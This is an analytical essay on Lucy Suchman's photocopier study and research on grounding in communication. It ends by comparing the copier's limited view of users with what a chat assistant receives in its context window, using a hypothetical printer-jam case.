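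By the time she was holding page 2, she was no longer looking to the instructions for guidance. She asked whether the display said to put it in yet, so she was already sure what the instruction would be and was only waiting for it. She then put the page in without the instruction. When the instruction to remove the originals reappeared, she began to read it out, "Remove the original", and started to reply that she had. But she changed the word as she spoke and said that she had *moved* the original and put in the second one. This let her treat an instruction that contradicted her as one she had already followed.

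The program was now waiting for an empty document handler so that it could finish the job, while the user, who had loaded page 2, was waiting for the copier. The mistake that caused this came several steps earlier, when she loaded page 1, and every display since then had seemed to confirm that she had done it correctly. Suchman concludes that a user who eventually discovers this sort of trouble will find its source difficult or impossible to reconstruct.

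### Would one more test have helped?

In a footnote, Suchman anticipates the fix an engineer will want for the three-page document, a sensor that counts the sheets. She grants that one could easily imagine a test requiring more than one sheet, but says it doesn't alter the basic point. Observers know what the user intended because they hear the user talk, and a test is a substitute for that. A test will solve some versions of the problem more easily than others.

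The sheet counter by itself would be a nuisance, because plenty of people copy single pages. But the questionnaire that Suchman reproduces in her appendix asks roughly how many images the user wants to copy, so a program with a counter could have compared the answer with the number of sheets and queried any difference. That would have caught this mistake in any user who had entered three. However, a user who believed that the copier took one page at a time might well have entered one, and the comparison would then have passed because her misconception had shaped both numbers.

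A designer could have addressed the loop without adding a sensor. The program's readings already showed that the document handler had gone up and come down again with no copying in between, so the designer could have set that pattern to trigger a message pointing out the sliding cover. The message would have been right for all three pairs who closed the BDA by mistake. But Jean's later trick of raising and lowering the document handler produced the same readings, though by then she knew where the cover was. Only what the two women were saying to each other distinguished the cases.

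Still, a wrong message would have delayed Jean by a few seconds, and a right one would have saved the others a lot of confusion. Suchman's footnote doesn't show that such patches aren't worth making, and a designer with her tapes could have made several good ones. But someone has to know about a mistake before writing a rule for it. Suchman learned about these mistakes by watching and listening to the people who made them, which the copier couldn't do.

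In the false alarm, the users had done every step correctly and the copier was in the state it should have been in, so a sensor would have had no fault to detect. An on-screen message explaining that the single copy was the master and that the five copies would come later would have helped, but a designer would have had to foresee the worry to write it. The only signs of the worry at the time were a remark about five copies, a few glances at the output tray, and two long pauses. The program registered only that the user had not yet opened the document cover.

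## Was not seeing the user enough to cause these failures?

The copier's program could barely perceive its users, and its users could tell it only what the buttons allowed. Either limit might explain why people got stuck in a loop or loaded only one page of three. If not seeing the user was enough to cause these failures, people who guide each other from separate rooms should have the same troubles. A telephone adviser can't see the machine or the caller's hands, but the caller can say "we already did that", and the adviser can ask what happened next.

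Suchman puts forms of communication on one scale, with face-to-face talk as the richest, other forms as restricted versions of it, and the exchange between a person and a machine as an extreme restriction. The research she cites and several later experiments suggest that one scale is not enough, because people who lose sight of each other mostly work more slowly, while people who can't answer each other make many more mistakes.

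### Instructions from another room

In the 1970s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute began work on the Computer-Based Consultant, a program meant to coach inexperienced mechanics. To find out what such coaching involved, they recorded pairs of people assembling an air compressor, one as expert and the other as apprentice, with little visual contact. In *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication*, Cohen (1984) adds that in the dialogues Barbara Grosz analysed most closely, the expert typed instructions to a third person, who spoke them to the apprentice and typed back the replies.

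Grosz thought the pairs understood each other because both kept the same part of the job in focus. They could tell which screw "the screw" meant from the step they were on, or because the apprentice had loosened it earlier. Jean and her partner needed the copier to share their focus in this way when they said they were doing the job again but meant only its second half. But Grosz didn't compare her pairs with others who could see each other, so we can't tell from her dialogues what problems the missing view caused.

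A 1982 thesis by Burke, which Suchman also describes, did compare conditions. Instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audiotape or in writing. Burke found that whether the two people could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Face to face, instructors gave a minimal description, then watched to see whether it was enough. On the telephone, they listened for a yes or for the apprentice to repeat the instruction in her own words. Instructors who would get no reply tended to over-explain, apparently trying to anticipate every confusion. The designer of the copier's displays also had to anticipate users' confusions.

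Cohen's experiment used the same toy pump. Twenty-five students learned to assemble it and practised on a research assistant. The next day, each instructed an apprentice in one of five conditions, with five pairs in each. Four of the conditions were Burke's, and in the fifth the pair communicated through linked keyboards and screens. Cohen analysed the telephone and keyboard conversations, in which expert and apprentice sat in different rooms.

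The telephone experts made 288 requests and the typists 134. About 70 in each condition were requests to assemble something, since the pump needed the same work either way. The biggest difference was in requests to find a part, such as "there is a little yellow piece of rubber", which made up 35% of requests by telephone and 10% by keyboard. Four of the five telephone experts regularly introduced parts this way, and none of the typists did. The telephone experts tended to check that the apprentice had the right piece before saying what to do with it, while the typists more often named the part and the action in one instruction, as the copier's displays did.

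As in the copier sessions, one typed conversation went wrong when the apprentice could not identify a part. The expert told the apprentice to put a quarter-inch "post" into a hole, and the apprentice replied, "i don't understand what you mean". The expert described the part again, as the red piece with four tiny projections, and the apprentice found it. Before giving the next instruction, the expert asked whether the apprentice could see the part involved. Once that had gone well, the expert went back to naming the part and the action together. Cohen compares this to changing gear in a car. The copier's users were just as puzzled by "document cover", but they could not get a second description.

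This evidence is fairly limited. Burke and Cohen evidently worked from the same recordings, so their findings count as one experiment, with five pairs in each condition. Cohen also mentions an unpublished analysis by Fertig that found no significant difference between the conditions in how often people misunderstood each other. With so few pairs, only a large difference would have been detectable.

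### What each medium allows

Experts check different things when speaking than when typing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, attribute such differences to the effort people need to make sure they have understood each other, a process they call grounding. People aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes.

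In Clark and Brennan's example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara showed she had understood it. He presented some words, and then the two of them worked on getting them accepted. How much work this takes depends on the purpose of the conversation. A listener can nod along to a story, but someone taking down a telephone number usually repeats it back.

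People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", continued attention or a fitting reply, rather than assuming it until someone complains. A fitting reply is especially good evidence because it shows several things at once. Barbara's "no" shows that she understood the question and therefore heard it. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, call this downward evidence. The copier's program made a similar-looking inference when it took a closed document cover as proof that the book was on the glass. But a user can close the cover with nothing on the glass, whereas Barbara couldn't have answered the question without hearing it.

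Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have. Face-to-face conversation has the first six in the table below. The first three columns follow their own table, in which typed chat appears as "terminal teleconference". The copier column applies their definitions to Suchman's machine.

| Feature | Telephone | Letter | Typed chat | Copier display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are in the same place | No | No | No | Yes, but the program registers only some parts of the copier |
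| They can see each other | No | No | No | The user sees the machine, but it can't see her |
| They can hear each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Messages arrive as people produce them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for actions the sensors register |
| Both can send at once | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turns stay in order | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly, though some displays follow the copier's own actions |
| The receiver can go back over a message | No | Yes | Yes | Only while it is on the screen |
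| The sender can revise before sending | No | Yes | No | The designer could, long beforehand |

Without one of these features, people have to ground what they say in some other way, and each way has what Clark and Brennan call costs. They name eleven, including the effort of composing a message, waiting for a reply, showing someone an object and repairing a mistake. On the telephone, talking is easy and pauses are awkward, so people say something rough and fix it as they go. In a letter, they can take their time, and they have reason to, because a misunderstanding may take another letter to clear up. Silence is also riskier in some media than in others. Clark and Brennan's example is Romeo, who killed himself when the drugged Juliet didn't respond.

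Clark and Brennan predict that tutors and students will misunderstand each other more often when typing than on the telephone, and that repairs will take more effort. Fertig's comparison does not support the first prediction, but its sample was too small to be strong evidence against it.

On Clark and Brennan's list of features, the copier display looks like a limited form of typed chat. Messages arrive immediately, mostly in order, and stay on the screen for a while. Yet the apprentice with the quarter-inch post got out of trouble by typing one sentence. The copier had no button for that sentence, and its program couldn't have interpreted it even if a user had been able to type it. Clark and Brennan's features describe the connection between two people, on the assumption that each can make sense of an unexpected reply.

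### Building Lego blind

Clark and Krych ran the experiment that best separates the effect of not seeing a partner from the effect of not being able to talk with them. A director had a finished Lego model and told a builder how to copy it from loose blocks. Each pair made ten models of six to eight large blocks, in shapes that didn't look like anything familiar. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's hands and blocks. In another 14, a low barrier hid them, but the two could still talk. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders worked from the tapes a week later, stopping and rewinding as often as they liked.

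| | Director sees the blocks | Director can't see the blocks, but they can talk | Builder has only a tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds for the builder |
| Models with a mistake | 5 of 140 | 7 of 140 | 39 of 100 |

The barrier doubled the time pairs took and, among the pairs whose talk Clark and Krych transcribed, the number of words they used. It made almost no difference to accuracy. Pairs spent much of the extra time checking. For one model that Clark and Krych timed closely, pairs spent 5% of the time making sure a block was in the right place when the director could see it, and 21% when the director could not.

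When the director could see, a builder called Betty completed a step without speaking. She picked up a blue block, her director looked at it and told her where to put it, and she put it there. The director then moved on to the next one. In a pair separated by the barrier, the builder, Ben, had to ask which yellow blocks his director, David, meant. Ben placed the block and then said, "But the green's still not attached." David said "yeah" and carried on.

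Ben's situation was much like that of the women at the copier who saw one copy instead of five. They all saw something that might have been a mistake, though the job was going as it should. The women got no reassurance, whereas David settled Ben's worry with a word. He could do this without seeing the green block because he knew the finished model and could hear that Ben was worried.

Of the pairs who used taped instructions, the best got two of the ten models wrong, as many as the worst pair who worked behind the barrier but could talk. The worst taped pair got all ten wrong. Clark and Krych gave that director's tape to a second builder, who got nine wrong, so most of the trouble was evidently in the instructions. A builder who could talk to the director would have asked about the unclear ones.

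The comparison is imperfect because the live directors could adjust between models. After each model, an experimenter showed the live pairs any mistakes, whereas the taped directors had described all ten models before anyone built anything. But the live pairs made so few mistakes that these corrections can't have helped much, although knowing that they had got a model right may have helped.

A more serious objection is that many people learn from instructions they can't question. Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists get no immediate response from readers but are generally understood, apparently because they have learned to write and revise with misunderstanding in mind. The directors in Clark and Krych's study were students speaking without preparation. Edited instructions would surely have produced fewer mistakes than 39 in 100, and the copier's displays were written in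 advance, so they could have been edited. On this view, better writing would have helped the copier's users more than conversation. Three pairs closed the wrong part, and calling the document cover "the small sliding shield" would probably have prevented all three mistakes.

I think the objection is right about that mistake, but the copier's displays also differed from a printed manual. A reader turns a manual's pages herself, so reaching the next page is no sign that she did the last step correctly. The copier changed the display for her, and users took the change to mean they had done the step correctly, even when they had closed the wrong cover. Better wording would have made this misreading less common, but to correct it when it happened, users needed some way to ask or a rule the designer had written for that case.

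### How much is a view worth?

Most real repair jobs are harder to describe than Lego models. Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003), in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, studied people repairing a bicycle. A "worker" used the tools and a "helper" gave advice without touching anything. In one conversation, the worker can't work out how the seat rails will fit into a groove, and the helper, who can see the clamp, suggests unscrewing "those nuts" a bit.

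They distinguish two uses of a view like this. It gives the helper what they call situational awareness, which means following the state of the job well enough to decide what to say next and when. It also helps with grounding, because the helper can see whether the worker has understood. The copier's sensors provided a little situational awareness, which let the program skip steps already done, but they didn't help with grounding.

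The findings on bicycles are less clear-cut than those on Lego. *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Miller and Siegel, 1996) reported that workers made repairs faster and more accurately when a remote expert helped them. But Fussell, Kraut and Siegel (2000) found that pairs working side by side were faster and more accurate than pairs with only an audio link, so losing the view reduced accuracy as well as speed even when people could still talk. The 2003 article draws on results from both earlier papers, so the three shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

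Fussell and colleagues also tried a video link, but it didn't help as much as working side by side. A camera shows the helper only part of what she would see in the room. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) lists some of the designer's choices, including whether to show people or objects, the camera angle, the level of detail and how often the picture updates. Seeing faces seems to matter least for this kind of work. In Clark and Krych's experiment, a second barrier that hid the partners' faces from each other made no measurable difference.

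In *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) tried to separate the two uses of a view in three puzzle studies. They conclude that a shared view helps in both ways, and that how much it helps depends on the view and the task. The effect of a missing view therefore can't be reduced to a single figure. For simple blocks, a missing view added about a minute and three quarters per model.

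### Trouble when one person doesn't know the plan

Copier users were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know the plan, and a telephone wouldn't change that. But people often deal with someone whose plan they don't know. Suchman describes a career counselling interview, recorded by Frederick Erickson and Jeffrey Shultz, in which the counsellor names each of a student's courses from last semester and the student gives his grade. Then, in much the same way, the counsellor starts on the current semester with "English 101?" The student has no grade to give for a course he hasn't finished. His expression changes, and he doesn't nod or speak. The counsellor says, "That's what you've got now," and the student nods.

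The copier's two-part job had the same kind of transition between parts, and users missed it too. The counsellor noticed the problem partly by looking at the student, but on the telephone, silence where he expected a grade would probably have been enough to alert him.

People can manage this with much less in common than a student and a counsellor. Brigitte Jordan and Nancy Fuller's 1975 article *On the Non-Fatal Nature of Trouble*, which Suchman cites, is about talk in a lingua franca, a language people use because they don't share a first one. Such speakers can't count on knowing the same words, so they run into plenty of trouble. The article's main point is that this trouble needn't end the conversation, because the speakers have ways of managing it.

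People don't always catch a misunderstanding in time. Suchman cites Jordan and Fuller on the garden path, where people discover the misunderstanding only later and may have to abandon the conversation or start again. The live Lego pairs also missed mistakes in 12 of 280 models, where both people agreed they were finished when one block was still out of place. Directors who could see the blocks missed five of these mistakes.

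So not seeing the user was not enough to cause the copier's failures. People who couldn't see each other took longer and sometimes did the job less well, but they asked about unclear words and mentioned anything that looked odd. The taped instructions, which were closer to the copier's situation, went wrong far more often. But none of these experiments included a helper who could hear the words without understanding them. Every live pair had both a way to speak up and a person who could understand what was said, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The copier's Help button provides a little evidence, since it gave users a way to ask and the program still answered the wrong question.

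Talk also helps only if someone notices a problem. The woman who loaded one page of three thought everything was going well, so a helper on the telephone would have had no reason to doubt it until the copies came out.

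## What did Suchman conclude, and what did her critics object?

Two people on the telephone can clear up a misunderstanding because each can hear signs of it and ask about them. Suchman concludes that a user and a machine lack these ordinary means of reaching an understanding together, because they have such unequal access to what is going on. In the last pages of the 1985 report, Suchman describes a user who draws on everything she can see, say and work out to understand the machine, and who sometimes gets it wrong. The machine only matches a small set of effects left by her actions to meanings that its designer prepared beforehand.

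Suchman's conclusion is about what the user and the machine each have to go on, which is a narrower claim than that computers can't understand people. She contrasts their situation with conversation between people, who work out their understanding together and on the spot, even when it seems effortless. Their ways of finding and fixing trouble are part of how face-to-face talk works, and rely on both people having access to the same world. Two users could look at the single copy in the tray together and ask each other about it, but neither could do that with the program.

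### What a designer can do instead

In March 1986 Suchman presented the study to a conference of conversation analysts. The text went unpublished until Suchman (2021), *Talk with Machines, Redux*, which added an afterword. She compares using the copier with a medical consultation, where the two sides are also unequal. Doctors and patients use a reduced and specialised version of ordinary conversation, but they can still draw on ordinary conversation itself, which is how the doctor could find out that his patient didn't know the word "palpitations". The copier and its user had no ordinary conversation to draw on. Suchman concluded that designing such a machine has less to do with simulating human communication than with "engineering alternatives" to the features of talk that depend on the situation.

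The 1985 report describes the most plausible alternative to giving the machine access to the user's situation, which is to give it a description of that situation. The copier's stored procedures were such descriptions. The user then has to cope with any difference between the events the designer imagined and those that actually happen. Suchman objected that designers treated the description as if it were the action, so nobody investigated how well the two matched. She didn't consider the difference a fault in itself.

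A designer can therefore work on getting the machine to detect more, showing the user how little it detects, and finding substitutes for what it can't detect. A counter for the sheets in the document handler, for example, would let the machine detect more. The copier's designers did best at finding substitutes, since checking the document cover worked quite well as a substitute for remembering the book. They did least to show users how little the machine detected. The displays listed some of the program's assumptions but didn't indicate which actions it could register.

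Joseph Weizenbaum had already seen why the second matters. In the 1986 talk, Suchman quotes his 1966 paper on ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He admits there that one of the program's main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding. To get people to supply the information it needed to correct its misunderstandings, it would have to reveal them, and he thought no program could hold an effective conversation until its makers changed that objective. The copier's displays had much the same effect as ELIZA's concealment, though nobody at PARC set out to conceal anything. The woman who loaded one page of three got no hint from them that the program couldn't tell how many pages she had.

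### The canoe and the rapids

The journal *Cognitive Science* held a forum on situated action in 1993. Two cognitive scientists at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the opening article, *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993). One of them, Herbert Simon, had helped to found artificial intelligence. They criticized a group of writers whom they read as denying that people can be understood as symbol systems.

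Vera and Simon define a symbol system as something with a memory for patterns that stand for things, processes that turn what the senses pick up into symbols, and processes that turn symbols into movements. On their account, a driver approaching a bend follows a rule like "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", though she isn't aware of the rule and feels that she is simply following the road. They reply that driving feels direct because practice has pushed a great deal of processing out of consciousness, and that this processing is symbolic. They therefore see situated action as one of the things that symbol systems do.

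Vera and Simon singled Suchman out for her account of plans. In her 1987 book, she wrote that someone facing rapids in a canoe plans a route down them, but that when it comes to handling the canoe "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on your skills. Vera and Simon thought experienced canoeists would find this very odd. Anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, because she might go over a waterfall or split her head on a rock. They added that stunt performers often say 99% of the work is in the planning. They also argued that Suchman had the wrong idea of a plan. In their view, a plan can be a strategy for choosing each action using the latest information, not only a fixed sequence of actions, and a good plan for running rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe strays off course.

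Suchman had commented on a draft of Vera and Simon's article, and she replied in the same issue with the five-page *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (Suchman, 1993). Her 2021 afterword summarizes her answer. Even when everything goes according to plan, she argues, carrying it out takes abilities that the plan doesn't specify and never could. A canoeist who keeps exactly to her route, for example, still has to judge, in moving water, whether she has reached the point where the route turns. Suchman says it is a mistake to read her as arguing that actions sometimes go as planned and often don't, and that people need situated action only when they don't. She sees plans as things people make and use, such as lists, flow charts and directions. People draw them up beforehand, refer to them on the way, and sometimes cite them afterwards to explain how things went. In an interview that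 Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes, she says that plans are useful in many ways but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

Duguid thinks the misreading was convenient for Suchman's critics. People obviously use plans, so by presenting situated action as an alternative to planning, Vera and Simon could defend something she had never attacked. But Duguid is rather easy on Suchman. Suchman herself wrote "abandon the plan", and a reader could understandably take that to mean that the plan stops mattering once the canoe is in the rapids. Vera and Simon also noticed that elsewhere on the same page she allows the plan to determine how the canoeist starts out, and they called the discussion contradictory at best.

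Vera and Simon also answer the more careful claim. They argue that a set of rules can be enough even if no single rule can list every circumstance in which it applies. Suppose the road forks, with one branch curving left and the other going straight on. The rule about curves needn't mention forks, because other rules direct the driver's attention and so settle which branch counts as "the road". Similarly, Mother Hubbard could notice that her cupboard was bare without listing all the foods that weren't in it. Where the other rules are missing, people do the wrong thing, which Vera and Simon say is common enough in everyday life.

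This is a fair point, and both sides can now accept that no single plan is complete. They still disagree about what makes up for what a plan leaves out, and a study of people using a photocopier can't settle that. Suchman thinks it is an open-ended competence that nobody can write down in full, while Vera and Simon think it is more symbol processing, which researchers can model piece by piece, and they cite 35 years of working programs.

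The copier is relevant to one part of the dispute, though, because what Fikes built is close to the flexible kind of plan that Vera and Simon recommend. The program chose each step afresh from the copier's current state, and it still sent Jean and her partner back to the start of a master copy they had already finished. A more flexible plan using the same readings would have made the same mistake. Vera and Simon could reasonably say that this is a complaint about one machine's sensors and the program's limited memory, since a symbol system as they define it has perception and a memory. But Suchman's conclusion about access still stands even if they are right about how the mind works.

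Another reply in the forum attacked Vera and Simon's idea of a symbol. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accuses them of a category error about symbols inside and outside the head, and quotes Allen Newell, who had written in 1980 that it "becomes a hypothesis" that a computer's symbols include the ones people use every day. The distinction matters for plans because whatever guides a shopper's hand to the beans may work quite differently from a written shopping list. (Vera and Simon thank Newell for sharpening their ideas, and he was one of the two men in the famous film who could not work the copier.) *Situated cognition*, a later philosophical assessment, credits Vera and Simon with rebutting many of the claims made for situated action but holds that they overlooked an important reading of the argument.

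The two sides nearly agree about newcomers. Vera and Simon doubted that designers could ever make computers transparent at first contact, since people don't learn to deal with anything, including each other, without practice. Suchman makes a similar point about the copier in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. Xerox had advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat who assured customers that they only had to press the green button. The people who struggled on her first set of tapes were scientists and engineers, so their trouble came from not knowing this machine rather than from a lack of technical sophistication. She argues that newcomers have to do some work to make sense of any instructions, however good. Firms buying new equipment should therefore expect to pay for time spent learning it, she says, though she adds in a footnote that marketing departments don't much like this message.

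### A criticism without an alternative?

Ivan Leudar, a cognitive scientist at the University of Manchester, was friendlier, though his criticism was in some ways more awkward for her. In his review of the 1987 book, part of *Book reviews*, he accepts that there is something badly wrong with a theory that treats actions as steps in a plan made for an imaginary environment. But he complains that Suchman's survey of that theory is too short to do it justice, and that the chapter introducing the copier study makes little use of the concepts she spent several chapters explaining.

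His main objection is that she doesn't explain situated action. People often act sensibly without deliberating, and he wants to know how they manage it. He says it isn't enough to list examples or to claim "we just do it", as others had. He thinks she is probably right to suggest that people produce their background assumptions when somebody questions what they have done, rather than carrying them in their heads, but he notes that she says little about how this happens. He concludes that serious readers will have to admit the force of her criticisms even if her alternative doesn't persuade them.

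Suchman could answer that she never set out to explain the mind. Her tradition studies the publicly observable methods people use, and the sequences on the tapes do show some of these, such as trying an action again to see it differently. But someone building a machine needs more than that. Her account describes how Jean helped her partner by watching her partner's hands and listening to her, but it doesn't explain what Jean did with what she saw and heard. Vera and Simon at least offer a possible explanation of that kind, though the driver's rule about left-hand bends is far from explaining what Jean did.

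The lack of a mechanism does less harm to the finding about access, because showing that the program never received the information Jean was using doesn't require a theory of how Jean understood her partner.

### How much can one copier show?

As evidence, the study has obvious weaknesses. Suchman examined one program on one copier. She chose tasks that she knew would cause trouble and gave them only to beginners. She had no comparison group working from the printed instructions or with a human adviser, and she chose which sequences to publish. She was also open about her stake in the result. In the preface to the 1985 report, she called the inquiry "admittedly and unabashedly interested", since she was judging the cognitive-science model against an account of action she was committed to. In the 2007 edition, she describes it as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry", better understood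 as a study of how people follow instructions than of how they use machines during ordinary work.

These weaknesses matter a great deal for some of her claims and hardly at all for others. One claim is that a program with this sort of access can treat a wrong action as the right one and then reassure the user that all is well. A single clear case proves that this can happen, even if she had picked it from the worst five minutes of a hundred hours of tape. The user who loaded one page out of three is such a case. It doesn't depend on Suchman's interpretation, because the program's code shows that any paper in the document handler met the requirement.

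Her account of what users expected is less secure. She prints their words, so readers can check that the women caught in the loop took a repeated instruction as a request to do something again. They can't tell, however, how many other users saw the instruction come back, realised at once that they had closed the wrong thing, and carried on. Three pairs are enough to show that the misreading comes easily, but a designer deciding what to fix first would most want to know what proportion of users make it.

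Nobody used the same copier with a human coach beside it, so Suchman compares her tapes with other researchers' recordings of conversation to argue that people would have cleared up these troubles easily. The pump and Lego experiments fill part of that gap, and they support her view that being able to reply is important.

Suchman makes her boldest claim in the 2007 edition, where she says that her analysis applies equally to the most recent conversational interfaces and identifies the defining problem of interface design. No study of one expert system could establish that, but the reasoning does carry over to other machines. If a machine receives only the actions that change its state, a user can do something different from what the machine is set up to assume and leave the same trace as the expected action. Finding out how often this happens with a given machine, and how much trouble it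 causes, requires studying that machine.

First-time users of a confusing machine are a poor test of Suchman's general thesis that improvising is part of all planned action, because you would expect them to improvise anyway. An earlier study is better evidence. In her 1999 interview, Suchman describes sitting with staff in PARC's accounting office while they processed expense reports and bills. They knew their jobs, and the work looked almost purely procedural. Yet the written procedure was closer to a description of a finished file than a list of steps, because auditors might pull out any file to check it. The staff had to work out, case by case, how to get from somebody's actual business trip to a file that an informed reader would accept. A supervisor who understood the rules thoroughly could tell a traveller which ways of doing something were allowed.

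In the accounting office, skilled people doing routine work also had to fit the procedure to the case, though this was one more setting studied by the same observer with the same interests. Unexpectedly, researchers in office automation welcomed the finding, because if office work depended on knowledge, that justified building more knowledge into their systems. Suchman had hoped to steer designers towards tools that leave people room for judgment. Her evidence was compatible with either response, and her dispute with Vera and Simon over plans ended in much the same way.

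### A gap, or a lasting difference?

In the 1986 talk, Suchman called the project of building a conversational machine preposterous "on the face of it", but said she didn't want to claim in advance that intelligence and conversation belong only to people. She wanted to examine the grounds on which researchers had begun to apply those words to machines.

In the 2007 edition, Suchman left the original chapters nearly as they were, partly because the book had been an intervention at a particular moment and partly because she thought the argument still held. In the new material, she shifts the main question from whether humans and machines are the same or different to when and how people draw the line between them, and what follows. She is interested in how a machine comes to look like something that acts on its own account, and she says explicitly that she doesn't mean to argue from first principles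 about whether machines can act.

Suchman continued to distinguish between people and things, however. According to Duguid, much of the new material engages with Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who tended to analyse people and things on the same footing, and Suchman ends by setting him aside. She worried that her earlier work might have privileged humans, but still insisted on a "durable dissymmetry among human and nonhuman actors". In the same passage she describes the differences as culturally and historically constituted. If history produced them, it could presumably alter them, so "durable" seems to mean long-lasting and hard to change rather than permanent.

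Her language about access in particular hardened. The 2007 introduction refers to "radical asymmetries" between user and machine that profoundly limit how far the two can interact in the sense that people do. She is describing only how events register with the machine, and a footnote adds that she doesn't think this covers everything people do with computers. In 2021 she writes of "enduring differences that matter" between persons and machines, and says that faster processors, bigger networks and massive collections of data had brought notably little progress towards systems capable of social interaction.

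Suchman gives two arguments for expecting the difference to last, and they are not equally strong. The first is that no plan can specify everything needed to carry it out, which she calls a "profound, and unsolved" problem for machines. If that is true, it is true of future plans too, but it limits a machine only to the extent that the machine depends on a plan somebody wrote for it, as the copier did. The second is that people make sense of things together, in a world that keeps changing as they act, and that machines lack the ability to take part. She writes of "significant and enduring limits" on the machine's side. Her main evidence from the decades since is the lack of progress, but neither that nor anything on the copier tapes can show that a limit is permanent.

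Duguid distinguishes two reasons a machine may fall short. The problem may be practical, in which case more computing power will fix it, or the designers may have misunderstood the task, in which case more power will only take them further in the wrong direction. In 2012, his example of a problem that computing power kept failing to solve was getting computers to handle ordinary language. He noted that the jokes about Apple's Siri sounded much like those about an Apple device of the early 1990s. Chat assistants have since made this example out of date, with the help of enormous amounts of computing power. Suchman's 2021 verdict also concerns systems that came before ChatGPT.

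But in 1986 she had already warned against treating language itself as the problem. She thought the ability to use language was inseparable from the more general competence people have as members of a society who know how to get along with one another. On that view, a machine could become fluent and still fail in the way the copier did. Her test, taken from Weizenbaum, was whether the machine could recognise that the person had misunderstood, and reveal when it had misunderstood the person.

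## What does a chat assistant see of the person using it?

A machine can detect that someone has misunderstood it only if some sign of the misunderstanding reaches it. The copier's program received sensor readings and the user's selections on a display, whereas a chat assistant receives sentences. Chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large language models that people use by conversing with them. Developers train these programs on enormous amounts of text until they can continue almost any text plausibly.

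ChatGPT accepted only text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. The main assistants have for years also accepted photographs, documents and speech, and some can draw on what a user wrote in earlier conversations. A user can now give an assistant far more information than the copier received, but the assistant gets much of it only if she thinks to provide it.

### What goes into a reply

Each time the user sends a message, software assembles the context window, which is the material the model can take into account when it writes the reply. The user can see some of this material on her screen, mainly her own messages and the assistant's earlier replies.

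| Material | Where it comes from | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user's messages and the assistant's replies | Type or speak |
| The developer's instructions | The company that runs the product | Nothing, and she usually can't read them |
| Custom instructions | The user, in the settings | Write them once |
| Photographs, screenshots and documents | The user | Attach them |
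| Speech | The user | Switch to voice |
| Memories of earlier chats | The product's software, drawing on what she wrote before | Often nothing, because the feature may already be on |
| Email and other connected accounts | Services outside the assistant | Connect them |

Developers put instructions before the conversation to set things like the assistant's tone, the subjects it should avoid and the tools it can use. A shop that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model writes its own instructions. Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its Claude apps, but users of many other products cannot look up the instructions those products use.

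A photograph of a printer's control panel may include an error code that the user would not have thought to type, but it shows only what she pointed the camera at. Voice input varies more between products. Some pass the audio to the model, which can then detect a pause or a worried tone, while others convert the speech to text first and lose most of that.

Memory does the most to change what an assistant receives without any effort from the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said she liked Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when she asks what to have for lunch. The technology site BGR reported in 2025 that saved memories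 were on by default everywhere except the EU. OpenAI leaves its newer version of memory off in workspaces for healthcare and other regulated businesses until an administrator allows it.

ChatGPT selects what seems relevant from a user's past conversations. It doesn't keep every detail of them or search them before every reply. So a user who asked about a printer last month can't be sure whether that conversation will affect today's answer.

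### What the user would have to mention

A chat assistant would still lack much of what Suchman recorded in her left-hand column. When Nora types her question, the model receives nothing about the room she is in, the three drafts she deleted or the minute she spent looking at the printer before typing. It receives information about what she has already tried only if she includes it. If her son types the next message, it appears to come from the same user unless he says who he is.

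A chat assistant also gets no record of whether its advice worked unless the user comes back and writes something. People often close the window when the advice works, and they also close it when the advice fails and they give up.

The copier's program had better information in one respect, because its sensors could register a change without anyone reporting it. After replying, an ordinary chat assistant does nothing until the next message arrives, although developers have begun to connect assistants to users' screens and other software.

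### A printer error in four columns

Suppose Nora's printer at home reports a paper jam. An hour earlier her son pulled out a stuck sheet, and a corner tore off inside. She doesn't know this. She opens the front of the printer, finds nothing, and asks an assistant for help. Suchman's four columns might look like this:

| What doesn't reach the assistant | What reaches the assistant | What reaches Nora | What Nora can't see |
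|---|---|---|---|
| Her son tore the sheet. She has looked only in the front. | A message that the printer reports a jam but no paper is stuck | Advice to switch off, look for scraps behind the rear cover, wipe the rollers and switch on again | The developer's instructions, and what led the model to these four steps |
| The printer stands against a wall, and she finds no rear cover. She skips that step and does the others. | Nothing | The same advice, and then the same error on the printer | Nothing new |
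| She starts to wonder what a new printer costs. | A message that the printer still reports a jam | A suggestion that a sensor has failed and a technician should look at it | The suggestion makes sense only if she checked behind the rear cover |

Nora did three of the four steps, but her second message could also have come from someone who did all four. The copier's program had the same problem with the closed document cover. Here too, the reply seems to confirm that she did what she should, so she may pay a technician to remove a scrap of paper.

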